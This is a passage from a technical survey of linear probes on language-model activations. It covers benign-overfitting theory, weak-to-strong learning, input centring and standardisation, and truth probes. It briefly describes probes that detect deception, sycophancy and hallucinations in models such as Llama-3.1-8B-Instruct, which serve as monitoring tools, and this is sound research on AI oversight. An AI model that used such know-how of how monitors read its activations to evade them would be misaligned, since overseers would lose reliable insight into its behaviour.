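Memorised noise does almost the least damage in the spectrum with the lowest r_0. It does about three times as much in the smoothly declining spectrum in the last row, even though no direction there holds even 5% of the variance. The effective rank of the whole spectrum is therefore a poor guide to this damage. The number of directions above the tail and the evenness of the tail matter more. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) likewise explains that a large tail rank helps because roughly equal small eigenvalues let the damage spread over many directions.

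Memorised noise is one of two sources of error. The other is that 200 examples may not be enough to determine θ*. Bartlett and colleagues' bound on this second error is proportional to ‖Σ‖, so a high-variance coordinate makes the bound much larger. In the running example, it rises from about 20‖θ*‖² to at least 2,700‖θ*‖².

In *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) replaced this bound with a sharper one that treats the two parts of the spectrum separately. The probe learns almost nothing of a signal in the tail. If the signal lies in a leading direction with variance λ₁, the probe misses a share of its variance of order (Σ_{i>k} λ_i / nλ₁)², which is about three parts in ten million for the dominant dimension of the running example. Under squared error, then, a high-variance coordinate does almost no harm if it is noise and helps a great deal if it carries the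 signal.

### From squared error to correct labels

A classifier needs only the right sign. Suppose a probe outputs 0.01 for every positive example and −0.01 for every negative one. It makes no mistakes, but its squared error is almost the same as if it always output zero. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with Gaussian features and labels given by the sign of a linear function, minimum-norm solutions classify well in a range of settings where their squared error is no better than that of a constant.

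The running example shows a milder version. With μ of length 4 in the ordinary coordinates, the probe's squared error on noisy labels is about 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the best linear rule and 1 for always outputting zero. The probe achieves only two thirds of the best linear rule's reduction in error, yet it gets the true label right about 96% of the time.

So classification is easier in one respect, but two parts of the regression theorem do not apply to it. The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of x, which is false for labels of +1 and −1. It also describes least squares, while many probes use logistic regression, whose limit is the max-margin classifier. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the least-squares and max-margin solutions coincide when the effective rank is high enough. In an experiment with 32 regularly spaced points, 16,384 Fourier features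 and 10% label noise, the solutions coincided when the features' scaling fell more slowly than 1/k². But Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* that a proof of this equality needs high effective rank in the whole spectrum. A theorem that sets dominant directions aside therefore gives no general guarantee for a logistic probe trained to its limit.

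Tsigler and colleagues instead analyse ridge regression, including the minimum-norm solution, directly as a classifier. Their data follow the mixture model with unequal variances and randomly flipped labels. For sub-Gaussian data with independent coordinates and no ridge penalty, their main condition is

Σ_{i>k} λ_i > c (nλ_{k+1} + √(n Σ_{i>k} λ_i²))

for some k that is small compared with n. With k = 0, the left side in the running example is about 0.005 times the bracket on the right. With k = 1, it is 3.7 times the bracket. Setting one dimension aside improves the ratio about 700-fold, though 3.7 may still fall short, since c is a "large constant" that the paper does not specify.

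Their analysis also gives the direction of the probe. With clean labels and well-separated classes, w behaves like

(Σ + (T/n) I)⁻¹ μ,

where T is the total variance of the tail. In the running example T/n is about 20, so the probe divides a class difference along the dominant dimension by about 36,900 and one along an ordinary dimension by about 21. The ideal linear rule, Σ⁻¹μ, would divide by 36,855 and 1. Among the leading directions the probe thus corrects for variance almost perfectly, while in the tail it behaves like a mean-difference probe. A mean-difference probe makes no correction anywhere, which is why a noisy dominant dimension ruined it.

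When some labels are flipped, w turns away from μ as the classes move apart, much as in Hashimoto and colleagues' idealised case. The bound on accuracy changes much less than the direction of w, and for very distant classes it depends only on the covariance, through the same conditions as in regression. Tsigler and colleagues have no matching bound in the other direction for flipped labels, so they only conjecture that the accuracy itself behaves the same way.

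### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a GPT-2-level model and found that GPT-4 often outperformed the weaker model. Errors in such labels are a harder problem than random flips because they depend on the input, so GPT-4 could in principle learn them.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, constructed a case in which the student can represent its teacher exactly, fits all the teacher's labels, and still learns the right answer. Both models are minimum-norm linear classifiers on Gaussian features, a setup they describe as a model of fine-tuning and of linear probes. The features have a spiked covariance, in which a few "favoured" directions share one large variance and the rest share a small one. The true label is the sign of one favoured coordinate. The teacher sees a subset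 of the student's coordinates, in which the favoured ones stand out less.

The procedure has three steps.

1. The teacher learns from n correctly labelled examples.
2. It labels m further examples, where m is larger than n.
3. The student fits these m labels perfectly and never sees a correct one.

Take n = 100. Let the student have a million coordinates, ten of them with variance 1,000 and the rest with variance about 1. Let the teacher have 10,000 coordinates, ten of them with variance about 4. Wu and Sahai's theorem describes what happens as all these numbers grow together at fixed rates. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50%. The student's accuracy depends on how m compares with

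(D_w/λ_w) × max(s/n, D/(nλ²)),

where D and D_w are the student's and teacher's numbers of coordinates, λ and λ_w are their favoured variances, and s is the student's number of favoured directions. Here the threshold is about 250. If m grows more slowly than the threshold, the student also tends to guessing. If m grows faster, the student's accuracy tends to 100%. The theorem stops at D/λ, which is 1,000 examples in this case.

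The teacher's weight vector has a small component along the true coordinate and a large total error spread over thousands of others. When the student fits the labels, each coordinate contributes to the student's output roughly in proportion to its variance times its correlation with the labels. The true coordinate has a thousandfold advantage over each ordinary one, and more labels make its correlation easier to distinguish from sampling noise. If S is the size of the true coordinate's contribution to the output and C is the size of all the other coordinates' combined contribution, the accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(S/C)/π. This is 75% when S = C and about 97% when S = 10C.

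The favoured directions in this theorem have less variance than the dominant dimension of the running example. Their variance stays below D/m, so principal component analysis would not find them even with all the data. This makes the result more striking, but it also means the theorem does not describe a coordinate with 90% of the variance.

The alignment is a stronger restriction. Wu and Sahai note that in practice the true direction is rarely one of the principal directions of the data, and that when it isn't, the error would move between two intermediate levels rather than from 50% to zero. They also expect the student to imitate its teacher if the teacher's mistakes lie along a direction the student gives intermediate variance, or if m far exceeds the number of coordinates. The topic errors in the last section were harmful for a similar reason, since they all pointed in the same direction.

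### Which mistakes the student keeps

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) extends this reasoning to a much wider range of representations. In its simplest example, the label y is a standard Gaussian variable. One of the student's coordinates equals y, and all the others are faint noise. The teacher's main coordinate is √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is independent noise.

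The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus a multiple of ζ. Its mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking y to 0.6y and 0.24 from the noise ζ. The student fits the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on the training set, using its main coordinate for 0.6y and its many faint coordinates for ζ. On new examples the faint coordinates contribute almost nothing, so the student predicts 0.6y and its error is 0.16.

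These figures are squared errors, and the improvement looks even larger if we count sign errors, because the teacher gives the wrong sign to about 22% of examples and the student's 0.6y always has the right sign.

The general theorem divides a representation into a principal part and a remainder. The training examples must be numerous enough to estimate the covariance of the principal part and its relation to the label. In the remainder, no direction may have much variance. The products between training examples must form something close to a multiple of the identity matrix, or else be negligible, and the products between the two models' training sets must also be small. Under these conditions, the student's shortfall compared with training on correct labels is approximately

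‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n,

where y is the vector of n correct labels, and P_w and P_s are, roughly, projections onto what the teacher and the student can express with their principal parts. The student inherits a mistake if the teacher could not avoid it and the student's principal part can reproduce it. Other mistakes may be fitted perfectly in training without affecting new predictions.

Two kinds of data relevant to activations meet the conditions. The first has a spiked covariance with a long, even tail. It requires many more than n² dimensions, so p = 4,096 again allows at most 64 examples if constants are ignored. The second has bounded vectors and a first effective rank that is low compared with n. It needs no tail, because the whole representation counts as principal, but the theorem then requires enough ridge regularisation. Low effective rank is therefore not a defect in itself, but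 it becomes one when a probe has to memorise wrong labels and has few low-variance directions in which to do so.

Xue and colleagues tested their formula with 52 language models. In one experiment, 22 embedding models supervised a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings of NV-Embed-v2, a setup very close to probing. In another, 28 smaller models supervised the full fine-tuning of Qwen-7B. In both experiments, the size of P_s(I − P_w), which they can compute without labels, correlated strongly with the student's error.

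That supports the idea that overlap between principal parts predicts which teachers work well, but it doesn't establish that the models' representations meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could not observe the true principal part, so in the embedding experiment they kept the directions whose variance exceeded a chosen fraction of the largest variance. This rule is fragile when one direction dominates. In the running example, a cut-off at a thousandth of the largest variance would be about 37, and the rule would keep only the dominant dimension.

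### When the data are not Gaussian

Several of these calculations assume Gaussian data, and activations with extreme values are not Gaussian. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) show in *Universality of max-margin classifiers* that this sometimes makes no difference. They compare non-Gaussian data with Gaussian data that have the same covariance and the same relation to the labels. In the limit where n and p grow in proportion, the max-margin classifier has the same margin and test error on both.

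They prove this for features with independent coordinates whose variances are bounded above and away from zero, and for features output by a single neural network layer with random weights, Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function. Their proof relies on the margin being determined by a number of examples proportional to n, so that no small group controls the classifier.

Neither case is a trained transformer. The result is also least convincing where a single coordinate dominates, because it depends on averaging. A probe's output w·x is a sum over coordinates, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. If one non-Gaussian coordinate supplies most of the output, averaging does not make the output close to Gaussian.

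Suppose a probe classifies examples by the sign of a single coordinate, which has class means of +0.8 and −0.8 and within-class variance 1. With Gaussian noise, the probe misclassifies 21% of examples. If the noise is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, positive examples have the value 1.8 or −0.2 and negative examples −1.8 or 0.2, so the probe misclassifies half of them. With class means of ±1.2, the error is 12% with Gaussian noise and zero with two-valued noise. Both kinds of noise have the same mean and variance, so an error estimate that assumes Gaussian noise can be too low or too high.

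Classes built from a few strong non-Gaussian factors can raise this problem in any number of dimensions. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) studies such classes, where each example is a class mean plus a linear combination of random factors. This setting is closer to activations than the one Montanari and colleagues study, since a topic or a massive activation acts much like a strong non-Gaussian factor.

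The condition on the tail seems more robust than these exact predictions. Tsigler and Bartlett assume sub-Gaussian data but do not require independent coordinates. This matters because LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations appear in two coordinates together. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers Bartlett and colleagues' criteria for minimum-norm least squares in a setting that includes non-Gaussian data. It also finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results when the fit minimises another norm, such as the sum of absolute weights. A probe fitted with such a sparsity penalty therefore needs its own analysis.

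### The shared condition and real activations

The theorems of Bartlett and colleagues, Wu and Sahai, and Xue and colleagues all require a tail of many directions with small, roughly equal variances, where a probe can fit wrong labels with little effect on its predictions. In all three analyses, the probe learns a concept poorly, or not at all, when the concept lies in that tail.

The second requirement is less strict in the mixture model. Tsigler and colleagues show that accuracy can be arbitrarily high even when μ lies entirely in the tail. A large difference between the class means adds variance along μ, so the concept need not lie along a direction that already has high variance within each class. In the running example, a μ of length 4 raises the total variance along its direction from 1 to 17, which is enough for good accuracy. Closely spaced classes don't have this advantage. Suppose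 the class means lie one standard deviation either side of zero, so that even the best possible rule gets 16% of examples wrong. With 200 examples and 10% of the labels flipped, the minimum-norm least-squares probe gets about 18% wrong if the concept lies along the dominant dimension, but about 44% wrong if it lies along an ordinary one.

A direct test on a residual stream would use the same tokens the probe uses, and measure r_k and R_k for several values of k and how much of the concept lies in the leading directions. The training set is too small for this, since 200 activation vectors give little information about a tail of 4,000 dimensions. But estimating the covariance requires no labels, so a researcher can run as much extra text through the model as needed.

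The published measurements of whole spectra do not establish how the variance outside the dominant directions is spread. Li and Subramani found a single dominant direction in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, which is consistent with the running example. But their finding is equally consistent with the remaining variance lying in a few dozen directions, in which case the theorem would give the opposite conclusion.

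Their counts for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. In its middle layer, 240 directions held half of the variance and 2,051 held 90%. Since variances are sorted by size, these counts imply that r_240 lies between 240 and about 2,260. This bound doesn't help with 200 examples, because the theorem needs a k well below n. The smooth decline in the table's last row gives fairly similar counts, with half of the variance in 278 directions and 90% in about 2,650. If Llama's variances follow such a curve, memorised noise would add about three times as much error to a probe with 200 examples as in the running example, even though no direction in Llama's middle layer dominates. Many other curves would fit the two counts just as well, including some with a much flatter tail.

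## Centring and rescaling the inputs of a probe

Most of the theorems above assume that activations average to zero, or that the two class means lie at equal distances on either side of the origin. Real activations have a large shared mean, and their coordinates differ greatly in scale. Before fitting a probe, researchers usually subtract the mean and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whether this helps depends on the fitting method and on where in the activations the label is encoded.

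### What a shared mean does to the inner products

With a shared mean m, the mixture model becomes x = m + yμ + z. Suppose m is at right angles to μ and to the deviations z. Every inner product between two examples then gains the same positive term, ‖m‖². If two deviations have squared length tr(Σ) and were orthogonal, adding m gives them a cosine of

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr(Σ)).

The average cosine equals 0.5 when ‖m‖² = tr(Σ). In the equal-variance version of the running example, a mean of length 64 produces this value, whereas the typical cosine without the mean was 1/64. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.885 in GPT-2's final layer, which would correspond to a squared mean 7.7 times the total variance if all vectors had similar lengths. A proof that relies on near-orthogonality does not apply to such data.

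The probe may still work, because a mean m orthogonal to everything else acts as an intercept. To shift all its outputs by b, a least-squares or max-margin probe only needs to add a component of length b/‖m‖ along m to its weight vector w. This increases the squared length of w by b²/‖m‖², which is tiny when m is long.

A probe without an intercept loses accuracy when the class difference lies partly along m. It must keep w·m small, or all its outputs get the same sign, so it can use only the part of μ at right angles to m. If ‖μ‖ = 2, the noise has variance 1 in every direction and m is very long, the best rule with an intercept is right 97.7% of the time. Without an intercept, the best accuracy falls to 92.1% if μ is at 45 degrees to m, and to 50% if they are parallel.

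The plain sum of labelled examples is more fragile. In the equal-variance example with ‖μ‖ = 4, the class difference contributes 2,560 to its output. If the 200 training labels split 107 to 93, the sum also contains 14 copies of m. With ‖m‖ = 64, these copies add about 57,000 to every output, so the classifier gives every example the same label. A mean-difference probe averages within each class before subtracting, so m cancels exactly from its direction. It still needs a correctly placed threshold.

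### Centring, a free intercept and a penalised one

Three common remedies are to subtract the training mean from every activation, to fit an unpenalised intercept b, and to append a constant 1 to each activation and penalise its weight like the rest. The first two are nearly the same, but the third can give a very different probe. For least squares and ridge regression, fitting an unpenalised intercept gives exactly the same weights as centring both inputs and labels and fitting without an intercept.

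Consider a max-margin classifier trained on one positive example at (51, 0.1) and one negative example at (49, −0.1). The examples are ten times farther apart in the first coordinate than in the second, but the first coordinate also has a mean of 50. The last column assumes that new points scatter around these two with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate.

| Fit | First weight | Second weight | Intercept | Error on new points |
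|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept | 0 | 10 | none | 37% |
| Constant feature, penalised | 0.04 | 9.62 | −1.92 | 36% |
| Unpenalised intercept | 0.99 | 0.10 | −49.5 | 0.04% |
| Centred inputs, no intercept | 0.99 | 0.10 | none | 0.04% |

Using the first coordinate requires an intercept near −50, which adds about 2,500 to the penalised quantity. Using the second adds less than 100, so the penalised fit turns 84 degrees away from the better direction. Appending 1,000 instead of 1 would divide the penalty on the intercept by a million, making it negligible.

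Centring without an intercept works here because the classes are balanced. If 90% of the examples are positive, the overall mean is much closer to the positive class mean than to the negative one. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and noise of variance 1, a probe along μ with its threshold at the overall mean would misclassify about a third of the positive examples. A perfect fit to the labels also becomes impossible, because the centred examples sum to zero, so the probe's outputs must too, but the labels don't.

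### Benign overfitting with a penalised intercept

Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extends Hashimoto and colleagues' theorem to a max-margin classifier with the penalised constant feature. The constant adds 1 to the inner product of every two deviations, so it is a small shared mean. The proof needs tr(Σ) to be large enough to dilute it. With flipped labels, the added requirement is

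tr(Σ) ≥ (C/η) (n/δ)^(2/k + 1/l) n^(3/2).

Here C is an unspecified constant and δ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. The exponents k and l describe how rarely an example's random scale g is very small or very large. In the mildest case, with k = 4 and l infinite, the right side is of order n²/η. Ignoring C and δ, this is 400,000 for the running example, while the total variance is 4,096 when all variances are equal.

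The original theorem already requires more than this. With four bounded moments, it requires tr(Σ) to be of order n^(3/2)‖Σ‖_F/η, or about 1.8 million here. Kondo proves that the original conditions are always stricter when every variance equals 1, so adding an intercept doesn't change how fast p must grow with n.

Away from that case, he warns, the added condition can become the stricter one. Dividing one requirement by the other shows that, in the mildest case, this happens only if ‖Σ‖_F is below about √n, which is 14 for 200 examples. A dominant dimension raises ‖Σ‖_F and so makes the new condition matter less. Small activations have the opposite effect. If all 4,096 coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.2, ‖Σ‖_F would be 2.6 and the new condition would be the stricter one. Multiplying every activation by 10 would then remove the problem, because the appended constant would stay at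 1, and it would not change the information in the activations.

The factor 1/η is also odd. Kondo interprets it as meaning that noisier labels require more dimensions, but 1/η grows as the noise falls. It appears because the proof works only if the errors in near-orthogonality are small relative to η. The requirement is a hundred times stricter at η = 0.001 than at 0.1, yet his theorem for perfectly clean labels has no such factor, so 1/η probably doesn't reflect a real need for more dimensions. Kondo notes that his conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and that the extra factors may be an artefact of his bounds.

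The theorem does not cover a large shared mean either. It places the classes at μ and −μ, so it shows that penalising the intercept does little harm when the best intercept is zero. The penalty ruined the probe in the example above, where the probe needed a nonzero intercept.

### Training probes with and without centring

An intercept without a penalty can still be poorly fitted if training stops too soon. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, had this problem when training linear probes on Pythia models with Adam. Some of their probes predicted a number rather than a class, such as the log-probability of a token, which averaged −6.93. Adam changed the intercept by about 0.001 per step, so it could move by only about 1.5 during training.

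With uncentred inputs, the gradient for w contains the average error multiplied by the mean activation m, which pushes w along the mean until w·m replaces the missing intercept. In Pythia-410M, the probe then explained a median of 66% of the variance in log-probability on new tokens. With centred inputs, w can't compensate in this way, and the median R² fell to −2.75, far worse than always predicting the average. The predictions still correlated with the targets at about 0.9, so the direction was good and only the offset was wrong. Centring the targets too brought R² back up to 0.51.

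A probe can therefore predict well even when its direction is distorted. To detect the distortion, Wang and colleagues also trained control probes on random labels. When neither inputs nor targets were centred, these probes pointed along the mean, and so towards directions that strongly affected the model's loss. Centring the targets largely removed the effect.

They then centred the targets throughout and compared centred with raw inputs for 12 linguistic concepts, using a measure they call Concept Energy. To calculate it, they took the share of the model's squared loss gradient that falls in a probe's directions, compared it on a logarithmic scale with the share expected for random directions, and subtracted the same quantity for a control probe. For each concept, they correlated the values with and without input centring across about 300 combinations of layer and training checkpoint. The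 rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They did not correlate probe weights or accuracies.

A high rank correlation means that the same layers and checkpoints scored high with and without centring, though the values themselves could differ. For one concept, how strongly a token depends on the token two places before it, the correlation was 0.94, but the median Concept Energy was 0.11 with centring and 0.22 without. The high correlation supports conclusions drawn from the ranking, but it doesn't show how much centring changed any one probe's direction.

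### Standardising as a change of penalty

Centring does not change the variance of any coordinate. Standardising also divides each coordinate j by its standard deviation σ_j, which affects any probe whose fit depends on the length of its weight vector w.

Let c_j = |w_j|σ_j, the amount by which coordinate j typically moves the probe's output. A ridge penalty is λ times the sum of c_j²/σ_j² on raw inputs and λ times the sum of c_j² on standardised inputs. Standardising therefore penalises coordinates equally for the same influence on the output. Without it, the penalty on the dominant coordinate of the running example is 1/36,855 of the penalty on an ordinary coordinate with the same influence.

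When ridge regression fits a single coordinate with variance σ² to n examples, a penalty of λ multiplies the least-squares weight by nσ²/(nσ² + λ). With n = 200 and λ = 200, the penalty halves the weight on an ordinary coordinate, which has variance 1, but reduces the weight on the dominant coordinate by less than 0.003%. After standardising, both coordinates have variance 1, so the penalty halves both weights.

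The coordinates in the running example are uncorrelated, so standardising them produces the equal-variance version. If the class difference lies in the ordinary coordinates, standardising raises the plain sum's accuracy above chance but, as the earlier comparison of the two versions showed, barely improves the minimum-norm least-squares probe.

Standardising makes a probe less accurate if the dominant coordinate carries the label. When the class means lay one standard deviation either side of zero along that coordinate, the least-squares probe got about 18% of new examples wrong. Standardising made the coordinate one of 4,096 with equal variance, and the error rose to more than 45%. A dominant coordinate could plausibly carry the label, given how well Rudman and colleagues could classify texts from a single outlier dimension in GPT-2. Standardising is a good default when a coordinate's variance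 is unrelated to its usefulness, but a poor one when few examples are available and the high-variance coordinates carry the label.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) standardise the probe's inputs because an equal penalty on all weights restrains high-variance coordinates too little, whether or not they are useful. Their logistic probes detect hallucinations, which are claims in a model's answer that its source documents do not support. A second model processes the documents, question and answer, and the probe receives that model's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. This average excludes the first token of the input, where Llama and Qwen models have their most extreme activations.

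After standardising, the researchers keep the 512 leading principal components. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores above a randomly chosen sound one. Probes trained on 15,090 answers reached 0.879 to 0.894 across four models. With all 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions and the same default penalty, they ranked the training answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.9995, but reached only 0.786 to 0.851 on new ones. Tuning the penalty instead of reducing the dimensions gave 0.886 to 0.900. Standardising equalises the penalty across coordinates but does not ensure that it is strong enough. These comparisons vary the penalty and the number of components, so they are evidence about the strength of regularisation rather than the effect of standardising.

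In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their logistic probes use standardised inputs, a ridge penalty of λ = 10 and no intercept. They say these settings match those in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). Omitting the intercept is reasonable here because the inputs are centred and the training classes are balanced. It also cannot change their AUROC scores by shifting the threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs.

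They compared these logistic probes with mean-difference probes on unfamiliar data. When the probes averaged scores over tokens, the logistic probes did better, with 0.722 against 0.679 for deception and 0.774 against 0.737 for high stakes. On last tokens, the mean-difference probe did better for deception, with 0.696 against 0.571. They computed the mean difference from the class means of the activations but fitted the logistic probe to standardised activations, so the comparison does not separate the effect of scaling from that of the fitting method.

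### Converting weights back to the original coordinates

The weights w̃ of a probe fitted to standardised inputs apply only to those inputs. The equivalent weights for raw activations are w_j = w̃_j/σ_j, and the new intercept is b − w·m. If the standardised inputs were also projected onto principal components, the weights are first mapped back to standardised coordinates. Rathmayr and colleagues write the result as S⁻¹Wv, where v holds the weights on the components, W maps them back, and S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. The deployed probe then needs only one dot product with the raw activation.

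Skipping the conversion to raw weights can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy while hardly changing its direction. Suppose that in the running example the standardised weights all have the same size, 1/64. The correct raw weights are the same except for the dominant coordinate's, which is 192 times smaller. The converted and unconverted weight vectors are less than one degree apart, with a cosine of 0.9999. But on raw activations, the unconverted weight on the dominant coordinate moves the output by about 3, while all the others together move it by about 1. If the dominant coordinate is noise, the probe's accuracy falls from 97% to about 72%.

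Moving an activation requires the opposite conversion, multiplying by the standard deviation instead of dividing by it. A step of w̃_j along coordinate j in standardised coordinates is a step of σ_j w̃_j in raw ones. If two coordinates have standard deviations 1 and 192 and standardised weights (1, 1), the raw weights are (1, 0.005) but the raw step is (1, 192). These two vectors are almost at right angles, so a researcher who adds "the probe's direction" to a model's activations, or deletes it from them, has to decide which one to use.

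Such an experiment can mislead even when the weights are converted correctly, because dividing by σ_j enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) checks for this by comparing the variation of activations along the converted direction with their variation along random directions. In most of the models tested, activations varied tens of times more along the converted direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention, the ratio averaged 1.0 on the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even. Deleting that direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but deleting a larger subspace, built from probes fitted one after another, removed almost all of the accuracy. The small effect of the first deletion is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the information.

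### Correlated and rotated outliers

Standardising fails when an outlier is spread over many coordinates, as with the rotated two-coordinate cloud. If the dominant direction of the running example pointed equally along all 4,096 coordinates, it would still hold 90% of the variance after standardising.

Elhage and colleagues found that extreme values in trained transformers tend to line up with coordinates, which favours standardising. But variation from other sources, such as subject matter, need not line up with coordinates, and standardising can leave a large share of the variance in one direction. If every pair of 4,096 standardised coordinates has a correlation of only 0.1, the leading direction has a variance of about 410, or 10% of the total. That is a larger share than the largest coordinate held on average in the final layers that Chakraborty and colleagues measured.

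A pair of correlated outliers does less harm. Even if LLaMA-2-7B's two massive coordinates were perfectly correlated, after standardising they would vary together along a single direction with a variance of 2.

Some probes also need the correlations between input dimensions removed. In the earlier shared-noise example, a mean-difference probe still misses the best rule after standardising but would find it after whitening.

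Rare extreme values cause a different problem. If a coordinate equals 2,500 at 1% of tokens, its standard deviation is about 249. Standardising reduces the extreme value to about 10, which protects a mean-difference probe well. It also shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation from 0.5 to 0.002, so a penalised probe can hardly use any information in that coordinate. The estimated standard deviation is also unstable, because it falls to about 0.5 in a sample with no extreme values.

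### Giving every activation the same length

A third kind of rescaling divides each activation by its own length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much information this discards. They trained linear probes on raw activations, on unit-length activations and on the length alone, using data on truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and the sentiment of short and long film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB). Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on raw activations, then on unit-length activations.

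| Model | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Sentiment, short | Sentiment, long | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 | 88.9 / 88.9 | 83.6 / 83.8 | 48–56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 | 84.0 / 84.0 | 92.8 / 93.0 | 88.9 / 88.9 | 50–57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 | 84.0 / 83.9 | 92.5 / 92.4 | 88.5 / 88.4 | 48–54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 | 83.9 / 84.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 | 91.2 / 91.0 | 45–52 |
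| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 | 76.1 / 76.5 | 87.5 / 87.5 | 79.5 / 79.9 | 53–56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 | 80.6 / 80.2 | 91.5 / 91.4 | 87.3 / 86.9 | 51–58 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 | 65.9 / 65.0 | 71.6 / 71.0 | 75.4 / 74.5 | 47–52 |

Removing the length of the activations never changed the probe's accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and the length alone was close to useless for predicting the concepts. The direction of an activation therefore holds nearly all the linearly readable information about these concepts.

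The test is more demanding when the vectors vary more in length. At the last token of a prompt, three quarters of the way through the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the length was only 6% to 9% of its mean, so scaling the vectors to unit length was nearly the same as dividing them all by one constant. In Gemma the figure was 53%, which makes its results better evidence, although its probes were also the weakest. Over all prompt tokens, the figure ranged from 126% to 479% in the Llama and Qwen models, where the first token's vector is far longer than the rest. The agreement at the last token may therefore not hold for a probe that scores every token.

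Scaling inputs to unit length can make a probe fail when some examples have a massive activation. A probe on unit-length inputs predicts the sign of w·x/‖x‖ + b, which is also the sign of w·x + b‖x‖, so its threshold on w·x depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the ordinary coordinates together have length 32, and some examples also have a massive activation of 2,500. At b = 0.02, the term b‖x‖ is 0.64 for an ordinary example and 50 for an extreme one. If the class difference moves w·x by 1 in either direction, every extreme example gets the same label. The weight on the massive coordinate can correct this only if it is within about 0.0004 of −b. On raw inputs, a weight of zero on that coordinate would classify both groups correctly.

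If every example has the massive activation, unit-length scaling can help. When its size varied by 5.5%, the massive coordinate held 95% of the raw variance. After scaling, it is almost exactly 1 in every example, so centring removes it. But scaling also makes the ordinary coordinates about 2,500 times smaller. An unchanged λ then restrains them about six million times as strongly, so the researcher has to tune λ again. If a dataset mixes ordinary and extreme examples, deleting the massive coordinate before computing the lengths avoids the shifting threshold, but also discards any information that coordinate holds about the label.

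## Mean differences and whitening in truth probes

Whitening goes further than standardising because it also removes correlations between coordinates. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used mean-difference probes with and without whitening to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In larger models, the plain mean difference predicted truth about as well as logistic regression. Adding it to the activations also changed the models' answers more than adding the logistic regression direction did.

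### Probes for true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark studied three LLaMA-2 models from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Their own datasets cover the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of two numbers, along with negated and combined versions. They also used three less tidy datasets from earlier work. They took activations at the full stop ending each statement, because copying activations from that part of a true statement into a false one made the model more likely to label the false one true.

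Let Δ be the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The plain probe classifies a statement by the sign of Δ·x, where x is its centred activation. The whitened probe replaces Δ with Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations. This is Fisher's linear discriminant (1936). Marks and Tegmark whiten only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset, because Σ may differ on other datasets. Their results on unfamiliar datasets therefore use the plain probe.

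In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whatever the fitting method. In the 7B model, the mean difference did worse than logistic regression. Massive activations may be part of the reason, since they occur at these full stops in LLaMA-2-7B but not in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation, and it fits the 70B model less well. That model also has massive activations at delimiters, yet its mean difference did poorly only when trained on the city statements and their negations.

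A truth probe might only detect probable text. To check, the researchers trained probes on 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated translations, where truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.89. The truth probes therefore use something beyond probability, though it could be a related property such as being widely believed.

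*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might learn such a direction. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict its next tokens. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements linearly.

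### Flipped labels and sampling error

Suppose the labels are balanced and someone flips a random share η of them. Among the examples labelled positive, a share 1 − η has the mean m + μ and the rest has the mean m − μ, where m is the shared mean. Their overall mean is m + (1 − 2η)μ. The examples labelled negative have the mean m − (1 − 2η)μ, so the expected difference is

2(1 − 2η)μ.
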